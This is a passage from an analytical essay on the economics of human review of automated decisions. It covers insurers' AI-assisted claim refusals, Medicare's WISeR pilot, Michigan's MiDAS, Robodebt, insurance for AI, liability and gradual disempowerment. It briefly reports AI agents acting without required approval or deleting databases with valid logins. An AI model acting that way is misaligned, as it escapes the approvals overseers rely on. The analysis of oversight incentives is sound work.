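where C is the claim, a the share of patients who appeal, s the share of appeals that succeed and k the handling cost. Appeals cost the insurer an average of $430 per wrong refusal, so it keeps $4,570.

In the review rule, the insurer's loss share is negative because wrong refusals save it money. If a doctor is paid $50 per check, one refusal in ten is wrong, and the doctor catches 60% of the wrong ones, each check costs the insurer $324, which is $50 in wages and $274 in lost savings. If the doctor caught 90%, each check would cost $461. An insurer that cared only about money would therefore prefer a less accurate reviewer, or no review.

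Even if every patient appealed, the insurer would still gain an average of $700, because a fifth of the appeals would fail. A penalty for each successful appeal could remove that gain, but the penalty would have to be very large when few people appeal.

| Patients who appeal | Insurer's average gain | Penalty per successful appeal that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4,991 | $3.1 million |
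| 10% | $4,570 | $57,125 |
| 50% | $2,850 | $7,125 |
| 100% | $700 | $875 |

A penalty of $57,125 is more than 11 times the $5,000 claim. It would also push insurers to pay doubtful claims, since wrongly paying one costs only the amount of the claim.

The $5,000 is a transfer from the patient to the insurer, so it is not itself a loss to society. Society loses when the patient's health gets worse for lack of treatment, and when people spend time on appeals.

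Some insurers gain less from wrong refusals than the example suggests. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover mostly older people. By law they must spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and improving its quality, so a plan close to that limit has less to gain from refusals. Many large employers also pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, so a wrong refusal saves the employer money. Six such employers have accused UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims and charging undisclosed fees, according to *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026). The accusations are unproven, but an insurer spending someone else's money has less reason to look for claims it should refuse.

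### Appeals as delayed review

Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the plan decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. The underlying analysis, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals and that 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded. Both figures are close to those in the example.

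An appeal provides human review only after a refusal, and only for people who ask for it. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the high success rate does not mean that four in five of all refusals are wrong. Some people also win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department got a better estimate of the error rate by having reviewers examine a random sample of requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of 2019. The reviewers judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

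If 13% of the 2024 refusals were also wrong, there were about 530,000 wrong refusals. Appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals, so at least 150,000 wrong ones remained. If the 80.7% success rate also applied to the refusals that nobody appealed, about 2.9 million wrong refusals remained. The sample makes the lower figure more plausible, but the sample is several years old, and appeals data alone cannot show how many wrong refusals remained.

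### UnitedHealth's care predictions

In 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care they will need. Potter, a longtime critic of insurers, follows the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

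The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The often repeated claim that the software has a "90% error rate" comes from those appeals, which are very weak evidence about the other refusals because so few patients appealed.

UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. But the health news site STAT obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under those conditions, employees could make every decision themselves and still have little freedom to depart from the software's predictions.

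In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The company has since had to hand over internal information, and the case was still open when Potter wrote in September 2026. No court has yet decided whether the software caused wrong refusals.

A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation, had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The figures do not measure how many of those refusals were wrong.

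### Cigna's batch refusals

Cigna's system, called PxDx, compared the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and sent mismatched claims to a company doctor, who could refuse them in batches. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that speed takes about 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes per claim.

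Cigna said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and does not prevent care, because the check comes after treatment. This timing makes the harm easier to undo than Lokken's, since Cigna can repair most of it by paying the bill later. But a patient who does not appeal may have to pay the bill. Cigna is still defending a lawsuit over the system, and Humana faces one over its use of nH Predict, according to Potter.

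The 1.2 seconds is an average from company records, while the claim that the refusals were improper remains an allegation. A mismatch can be so clear that nobody needs to read the file, in which case the doctor's signature added nothing. When the mismatch was less clear, 1.2 seconds was too short for the doctor to discover a mistake.

### A pilot that pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot in six states. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain.

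CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out how the companies earn money. For each refusal that stands,

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when it pays for the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. With a benchmark of $5,000 and a discount of 10%, a company with a top quality score earns $1,125 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

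The worst quality score lowers the payment by only 10%, to $1,012.50. A company could make up the difference by refusing 11% more requests. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of doing reviews, as Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). A law firm's guide, *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, calls WISeR a departure from laws that generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

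CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company must handle the resubmissions at its own expense. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. A company also loses its payment if an appeal succeeds.

A formal appeal can begin only after Medicare refuses a bill, so a doctor who wants to appeal must first provide the treatment and risk not being paid. If the patient gives up and the doctor does not resubmit the request, there is no bill to appeal and the company keeps its money. The clinician who reviews the refusal works for a company that earns more when refusals stand.

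### The first results from WISeR

EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", but adds that CMS's letters to the companies do not show whether any patient lost necessary care.

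The Texas figures are more encouraging. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, which runs the Texas pilot, approves about 62% of requests on first submission, and that the share rises to 84% after a physician's review. At $1,125 each, those 22 extra approvals per 100 requests would cost Cohere $24,750 in payments. Some may have come from better paperwork, but the figures suggest that reviewers do not simply follow their employer's financial interest.

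Delays caused problems even for patients whose requests were approved. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals took an average of 15 to 20 days in April 2026, compared with one to three days before the pilot, according to figures published by Senator Cantwell's office. Poor preparation caused much of the delay. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, although it would earn nothing by doing so.

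The best evidence on how much care patients received comes from a study that compared treatment in the six states with treatment elsewhere. Patients there received steroid injections 15% less often than expected in the first half of 2026, and other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was larger in the first three months than in the next three.

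*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports on some other treatments that Medicare had planned to include in WISeR but never did. Their use fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the pilot probably caused most of the larger falls. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, or how much of it doctors had stopped requesting because of the paperwork.

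### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Public bodies can also gain from wrong decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. When records of someone's earnings didn't match, MiDAS could send questions, treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud and issue a demand for money without an employee reviewing the case. Many people never saw the questions because MiDAS sent them to online accounts they no longer used.

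The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest. A person accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 therefore owed at least $5,000. The state took some of the money from wages and tax refunds. In the insurance example, an error saves the insurer at most the value of the claim, but here an error could bring the state several times the value of the benefits.

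In 2017 the agency finished reviewing its past decisions. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, or about 34,000. The error rate was high even when an employee had been involved in some way, with 44% of 22,589 findings wrong, or about 10,000. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between the error rates does not measure how much the employees helped.

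The Guardian reported in 2016 that the agency fund that received most of the fines had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and that state lawmakers were planning to use $10 million of it to balance the budget. Even if nobody intended false accusations, an agency whose income from penalties is rising has less reason to ask whether its software works.

By August 2017 Michigan had returned about $21 million. Five years later, the state's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The public ultimately covered the cost through state funds. The refunds came too late for some victims, who had already gone bankrupt.

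### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency made a different error on a larger scale. Welfare payments there depend on fortnightly income, but the tax office holds annual totals. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, the government spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as evidence of what they had earned while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment, even though they had reported everything correctly.

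Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By design, the scheme therefore saved staff time and shifted work to recipients, who were often poor or ill.

In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. An overall error rate is hard to state because averaging alone could not prove any of these debts, but some people had been overpaid, and the government did not know which ones.

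Appeals gave the government an early chance to stop using averaging. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings to a higher level, where a decision would have attracted more attention, and it kept using the method until November 2019. It could treat each loss as the cost of one case, like the $430 in the insurance example.

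A settlement in 2020 provided refunds, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. These costs too fell on taxpayers rather than on the officials and ministers who had approved the scheme.

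### The case for refusing claims

An insurer that approved everything would also harm patients. A steroid injection or a back operation carries risks, and a patient who would not benefit is better off without it. The USC Schaeffer Center says prior authorisation could steer patients away from unnecessary treatments as well as reduce waste. Levin-Scherz makes a similar argument about elective procedures with no clear evidence that they work.

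Doctors have a financial interest in the opposite error, providing unnecessary care. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticises WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to provide too many. A doctor could earn $5,000 from a useless operation, and the patient may never find out it was useless, let alone complain.

Human reviewers without a share of the savings also refuse many requests. KFF found that in 2024, before WISeR, traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of prior authorisation requests, three times the Medicare Advantage rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because traditional Medicare required prior authorisation for only a few services, chosen partly because of past abuse. Still, its rate shows that a high refusal rate is not by itself a sign of AI or of a profit motive.

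Automation can also speed up approvals. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, recognise this benefit but warn about reports of inappropriate refusals. CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, says it approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, according to California Insider. Software that can only approve requests cannot wrongly deny anyone care, so it makes sense to automate clear approvals and have reviewers handle possible refusals. If the software wrongly approves some requests, the insurer may pay for unnecessary treatment, which gives it a reason to keep the software accurate.

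### Data that would separate good refusals from bad

Appeal rates depend on both the quality of decisions and patients' willingness to fight them. A regulator could avoid this problem by having independent clinicians judge a random sample of refusals, appealed or not, using the same files that the insurer saw. If 13% were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. Adding approved requests to the sample, with the insurer's decisions hidden, would reveal wrong approvals and make it harder for the clinicians to guess what the insurer had decided.

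Coverage rules can be too strict or too generous, so the regulator would also need to know what happened to patients. Comparing patients whose requests were approved with those whose requests were refused could mislead, because the two groups probably differed in health from the start. If an insurer assigns requests to reviewers at random, the regulator could instead compare the patients of strict and lenient reviewers. If the strict reviewers' patients received less treatment but were just as healthy a year later, the extra refusals probably prevented waste. More emergency admissions among them would suggest that the refusals did harm.

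Each record should contain the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the time the reviewer spent and any documents that arrived later. Regulators could then see whether reviewers ever disagree with the software and whether appeals succeed because of new evidence or because of mistakes in the original decision. They would also need to know how many patients gave up after a refusal, since those patients don't appear in appeal or billing records.

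A random sample could also support a penalty that does not depend on appeals. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims of $5,000 each and the sample indicates that 130 refusals were wrong. At the appeal rates in the example, the insurer gained about $594,000 from those errors. A penalty of that amount would remove the gain, including the part that came from patients who never appealed.

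## Whether competition, reputation and insurance protect human review

A penalty based on sampled refusals needs a regulator to impose it. Even without a regulator, a careless firm may lose customers, see its share price fall, or have to accept stricter contracts and more expensive insurance. These pressures work only if someone outside the firm can tell that it has dropped its checks, or if the firm loses money when the checks are missing.

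### Two firms and a check that customers cannot see

Suppose two firms sell the same online account to 2,000 customers, each of whom makes one account recovery request a year. A firm charges $20 a year with human review and $17 without it. Running an account costs $10, excluding review and the fraud it would prevent. As before, reviewing a request costs $4 and prevents $12 of fraud, a tenth of which the firm would otherwise bear. The firm earns $6 on an account with review and $5.80 on one without.

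Customers see only the price. They split evenly between firms that charge the same price, and 1,600 of them choose the cheaper firm if the prices differ.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | Each earns $6,000 | A earns $2,400, B earns $9,280 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns $9,280, B earns $2,400 | Each earns $5,800 |

Firms A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, since each earns more by dropping review whatever the other does. Both drop it, and each ends up with $200 less than if both had kept it. Customers do much worse than the firms, because each saves $3 on the price but bears another $10.80 of fraud.

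Speed has the same effect as price. An owner notices that recovery took five seconds instead of two days, but cannot tell that nobody looked at the request.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper about rivalry between states, describes a long literature in which competition and externalities together produce a race to the bottom. In this example, the externality alone is enough to make a firm drop review. A monopolist charging $20 would also drop it, since that saves $4 and adds only $1.20 to its fraud losses. A monopolist that wanted to protect its customers could afford to keep review, but competition makes that harder. If firm A kept review out of conscience after firm B had dropped it, A would give up $3,400 of its $5,800 profit.

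If customers could see the checks, they would realise that the $17 account really costs them $27.80. Suppose 1,600 of them then chose the reviewed account. The only firm to drop review would earn $2,320, and the only firm to keep it would earn $9,600, so both would keep it. Making the firms bear half of the fraud losses would also lead them to keep review, even if customers still couldn't see the checks. Profit on an unreviewed account would fall to $1, and each firm would earn more by keeping review, whatever the other did.

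### The market for lemons

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. In Anderson and Moore's example, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that, so only the bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000.

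Anderson and Moore argue that buyers of software can't easily judge how secure it is. Any supplier can claim that its product is secure, so buyers have no reason to pay more for the claim and suppliers have little reason to make it true. Human review is at least as hard to judge from outside. Two firms can promise that people oversee important decisions, even if one gives reviewers four minutes per decision and the other gives them ten seconds.

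A guarantee can be more convincing than a promise, because it costs a careless firm more. In the account recovery example, a firm that repaid every fraud victim in full would spend an average of $20 a request without review and $12 with it ($8 for fraud and $4 for the review). American Express's commitment to cover some errors by AI agents is a limited guarantee of this kind. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to guarantee the results of machine work to become a competitive advantage, and call the business of selling such guarantees "Liability-as-a-Service". However, repayment does little for an account owner whose private messages are already public.

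Certificates are cheaper than guarantees but can attract untrustworthy firms. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2006 that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and the organisation that issued the seal did not check strictly enough to keep them out.

### How long a bad reputation lasts

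The share price evidence comes mostly from data breaches. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that a company's shares fell about 0.6% on the day a breach became public. The loss grew over the next day, then shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% fall in share price is a $60 million loss. If human review lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by ten percentage points, it would be worth $6 million a year to shareholders, enough to pay for 1.5 million checks at $4 each. But a manager who expects the price to recover within a week may ignore the loss.

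Customers sometimes react for longer. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found weaker sales growth at large firms and retailers after attackers took customers' financial information. These studies cover breaches that became public. They do not measure the effects of quietly removing reviewers, and firms with many reviewers can also suffer breaches.

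In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automated update to live software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in two weeks, partly because the whole market was falling, but recovered by November. CrowdStrike reported that it had kept customers who accounted for about 97% of its subscription revenue. Those customers may have forgiven the company, or they may have had long contracts and found it too much trouble to switch.

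Instagram's users are even less free to leave, because their friends and followers would stay behind. A platform can therefore have a poor reputation for account support and lose few users over it.

Reputation seems to matter more in the self-driving car industry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a good safety record has helped firms succeed. They think Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because Cruise lost its licence, and that safety problems contributed to Uber's failure at self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by contrast, predicts that such companies will cut corners unless they face enough regulation and clear industry standards.

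The Cruise case fits both arguments, since a state regulator, not passengers, took away the company's licence. Crashes also happen on public streets, where reporters and officials can count them. The customer service problems at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were easy to see too, whereas the wrongful refusal of a medical claim happens in private.

### What business customers can demand

A company that buys software to pay its suppliers can require human review in the contract. It might insist that an employee approve every payment above $50,000, and on the right to inspect the records. It can also ask for an indemnity, which is the software vendor's promise to cover certain losses. Someone opening a social media account, however, gets standard terms and can only accept them or go elsewhere.

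Suppliers often limit their indemnities, commonly to around a year's fees. If the software costs $200,000 a year and a wrong action costs the buyer $5 million, a supplier with that limit bears at most 4% of the loss. The approval clause may then protect the buyer better than the indemnity, especially if the buyer's own employee does the approving, because that employee works for the company that will lose the money.

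Smaller buyers can use an existing standard instead of negotiating each term. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance, created one such standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. The accountability requirements in AIUC-1 cover formal approval processes, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

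Contracts protect the parties that sign them. A health insurer could require its software supplier to pay for every wrongly approved claim, because those claims cost the insurer money. It has no financial reason to require the same for wrongly refused claims, and patients take no part in the negotiation.

### How a premium could pay for a reviewer

Suppose a company's AI agent makes 10,000 large payments a year and, without review, sends an average of one to the wrong place, at a cost of $200,000. Reviewing all of them at $4 each would cost $40,000 and prevent 60% of the loss, or $120,000. If an insurer covers the loss and charges the same premium with or without review, the company saves $40,000 by dropping review, and the insurer pays an average of $120,000 more in claims.

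An insurer that can see whether human review takes place can set its premium accordingly. If it charges expected claims plus 25%, the premium is $250,000 without review and $100,000 with it. The $150,000 discount more than pays for the reviewers.

The insurer offers the discount only because the company would otherwise have to bear the loss. If nine tenths of the harm fell on people who could not make the company pay, the insurer would expect a tenth of the claims, and the discount would shrink to $15,000. The company would then save money by dropping review. Insurance can pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it adds little where the company has no liability.

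The insurer also needs evidence that review reduces claims. Suppose 1% of clients without review make a claim each year, compared with 0.4% of those with it. The insurer would need to follow about 3,000 clients in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting that difference. By then many of them would probably be using a different AI model, and the figures might no longer apply. Tests with planted errors could help sooner, because they directly measure the share of errors a client's reviewers catch.

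### When every client fails at once

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, so an error that would have affected one unit leads to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers depend on their clients having losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never face more than 18 in a year. But if all the clients use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other.

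The table assumes that the insurer sets its premium at expected claims plus 8% a year on the extra money it must hold to survive the worst year in a hundred. With review, 60% of clients catch the error that would have led to a claim.

| | Premium without review | Premium with review | Discount for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | $10,640 | $4,400 | $6,240 |
| One fault shared by all clients | $89,200 | $35,680 | $53,520 |

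The shared fault makes cover more than eight times as expensive, although the average loss is the same. It also makes review worth far more to the insurer, because reviewers who catch the error at some clients prevent part of the losses. This benefit disappears if the error looks so plausible that reviewers everywhere approve it.

In practice, an insurer that faced such a risk might limit how much it pays, or refuse to cover AI at all, rather than offer the larger discount.

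### Exclusions for AI

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons compares it with "silent cyber" about 20 years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and then built a separate market for cyber insurance. That market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

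In January 2026 ISO, the organisation that drafts standard forms for most US general liability insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes two narrower forms. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes harm from products and completed work.

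It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. Jergler reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but a person who helped write them did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly, but thought some would hold back to avoid losing customers, or would cover the risk for a higher premium.

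Insurance brokers have reason to dislike broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the large broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Policies that don't mention AI also cause confusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still had not addressed AI in their wording in September, which could lead to disputes over claims.

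The exclusions do little to reward human review. They depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, so a firm whose staff check every output could lose as much cover as a firm that checks nothing. They also matter less for payments than for physical accidents, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and damage rather than lost money. The insurer Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* points out that payroll fraud committed with a deepfake voice is still a crime loss. On that view, many AI losses belong under the crime, cyber and professional policies that firms already buy.

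Cyber policies may not fit AI agents well because, as Rooprai and Saini explain, they usually expect a specific security event, such as an employee gaining unauthorised access to data. It is not clear that an agent deleting a database with its own valid login would count. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording in August 2026. Lockton Re (2026), part of an insurance broker, and the AI insurer Armilla also report that traditional insurance categories were not designed for the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems.

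### Policies for AI, and whether they require approval

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance against risks such as an AI model performing worse than promised or producing false information. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to tie insurance for AI agents to a safety standard. In February 2026, AIUC insured agents made by the voice software company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses from false output, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

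From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a separate insurance policy for US businesses that use AI agents. One event that triggers cover is an agent acting "without required approval", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy can also repay money that a business lost through unapproved actions and could not recover.

This coverage protects the business when an agent ignores an approval rule, but it does not oblige the business to require approval. By itself, it could make a manager worry less about whether the rule works. Cowbell could counter that by charging lower premiums to clients whose approvals are effective, or by making clients pay the first part of each loss.

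No insurer appears to have publicly made human approval of an agent's actions a general condition of cover, although insurers may ask about it privately when they assess a client. AIUC comes closest. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires an alert system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, but an alert may reach the reviewer after the action has taken effect. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC gave an example of the evidence a firm might supply for a high-risk use, which included the points at which a human must approve an action.

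AIUC's founders argue that they have a reason to certify strictly, since they lose money when a certified agent causes a claim. The issuer of a privacy seal has no such reason. Even so, AIUC will care about human review only as far as it prevents insured losses.

Insurers may be taking more interest in human review. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. If that happens, a firm that removed its reviewers might pay a higher premium at its next renewal.

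### Firms that cannot pay for a disaster

Liability has less effect on a firm that could not pay the damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell showed that judgment-proof firms, those that might cause more harm than their assets could cover, take too little care, engage in too many dangerous activities and buy too little insurance.

Suppose a start-up with $2 million runs an agent that can change its clients' live databases. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent does $50 million of damage. Human review would cost $60,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.4%, preventing an average of $300,000 of harm a year. The benefit to society would therefore exceed the cost. But the start-up cannot lose more than its $2 million, so review would save it only $12,000 a year on average, and it does not pay for review. A firm would need at least $10 million before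 review paid for itself.

Without human review, insurance for the whole $50 million would cost the start-up at least $500,000 a year. Its own expected loss is only $20,000, so most of the premium would protect other people. The start-up will probably buy a much smaller policy or none.

A government could make full insurance compulsory. If the insurer could see whether the start-up had reviewers, it would charge at least $300,000 less when they were in place, and the start-up would hire them. If the insurer could not see this, compulsory insurance would make things worse, because the start-up would lose even its $12,000 incentive to take care.

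Insurance exclusions for AI affect rich and poor firms differently. A large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to keep human review. A start-up that loses its cover has too few assets to pay for most of the damage it might cause, and its victims no longer have an insurer to claim from. A large company can also limit what it would have to pay by running a risky service through a subsidiary with few assets.

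### Whether competition will remove people from decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the competitive argument to a whole society. It argues that people could lose influence over their future without any AI seizing power, because machines become the more competitive choice for one function after another, including work, decisions, art and companionship. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If that need fades, they have one less reason to treat people well. A firm that drops human review under price pressure would be a small part of this process, which would also weaken the customers and voters who might have objected.

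Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI could transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They urge serious institutional reform and a wide range of defences, with more attention to society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They also criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. For example, they point out that slow clinical trials may limit the benefits of AI in medicine, and want researchers to ask how to make testing faster. Applied to human review, this would mean looking for quicker ways to catch the same errors before defending every existing sign-off requirement.

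The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kapoor and colleagues mainly make a claim about the speed of change and Kulveit and colleagues about its direction. People could gradually lose influence over decades while organisations changed slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on competition continuing to push in the same direction even after people notice the harm.

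Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the competitive argument in their earlier essay. They expect that if a person must approve every AI decision, the review will usually either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. They regard such approval as an extreme form of oversight and predict that people will invent other forms. Both sides therefore expect approval of individual decisions to decline, but disagree about whether something equally protective will replace it.

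The evidence so far is mixed. Within about a year, the software company that doubled its output was producing more than its human reviewers could check. That is faster than the argument that organisations change slowly would suggest, but the company also added AI reviewers and saw no sudden drop in quality. Michigan's unemployment agency removed human review even though it had no competitors, so competition is not the only cause of such removals.

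## Laws that require a human decision

A government that wants firms to keep a worthwhile check can make them pay for the harm they cause, or it can require the check. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors in this choice: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each method costs to run.

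Liability usually makes better use of what firms know than rules do. A firm knows its own fraud rate and staff better than an inspector does, and it will use that knowledge if it has to pay for its mistakes. Rules often work better when a firm is too small to pay for a disaster, or when victims rarely sue because their losses are small. Either can be cheaper to run. Liability avoids the expense of inspecting careful firms, because courts deal only with harm that has happened.

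Suppose three online services differ only in how much harm a thief does. A four-minute check costs $4 and stops 60% of thieves. An eight-minute check costs $8 and stops 75%. Each firm pays a tenth of the losses in liability, because few victims sue. A regulator who can't tell the services apart orders all three to spend at least four minutes checking each request.

| Average fraud loss per request | Best check for society | Liability alone | Rule alone | Both |
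|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | None | None | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| $20 | 4 minutes | None | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| $400 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Net benefit of one request to each service | $300.00 | $292.00 | $241.20 | $297.20 |

The rule preserves the check at the middle service, and liability gives the riskiest service a reason to do more than the minimum. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also concludes, more generally, that using regulation and liability together is usually better than using either alone.

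Even a firm that pays for all the damage may choose the wrong precaution. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, models a software company that can prevent attacks or find and fix flaws later. Customers can protect themselves once they hear of a flaw, but this takes them time. Their precautions reduce the damage the company must pay for, and the company ignores the time they spend. It therefore spends too little on prevention and too much on later repair.

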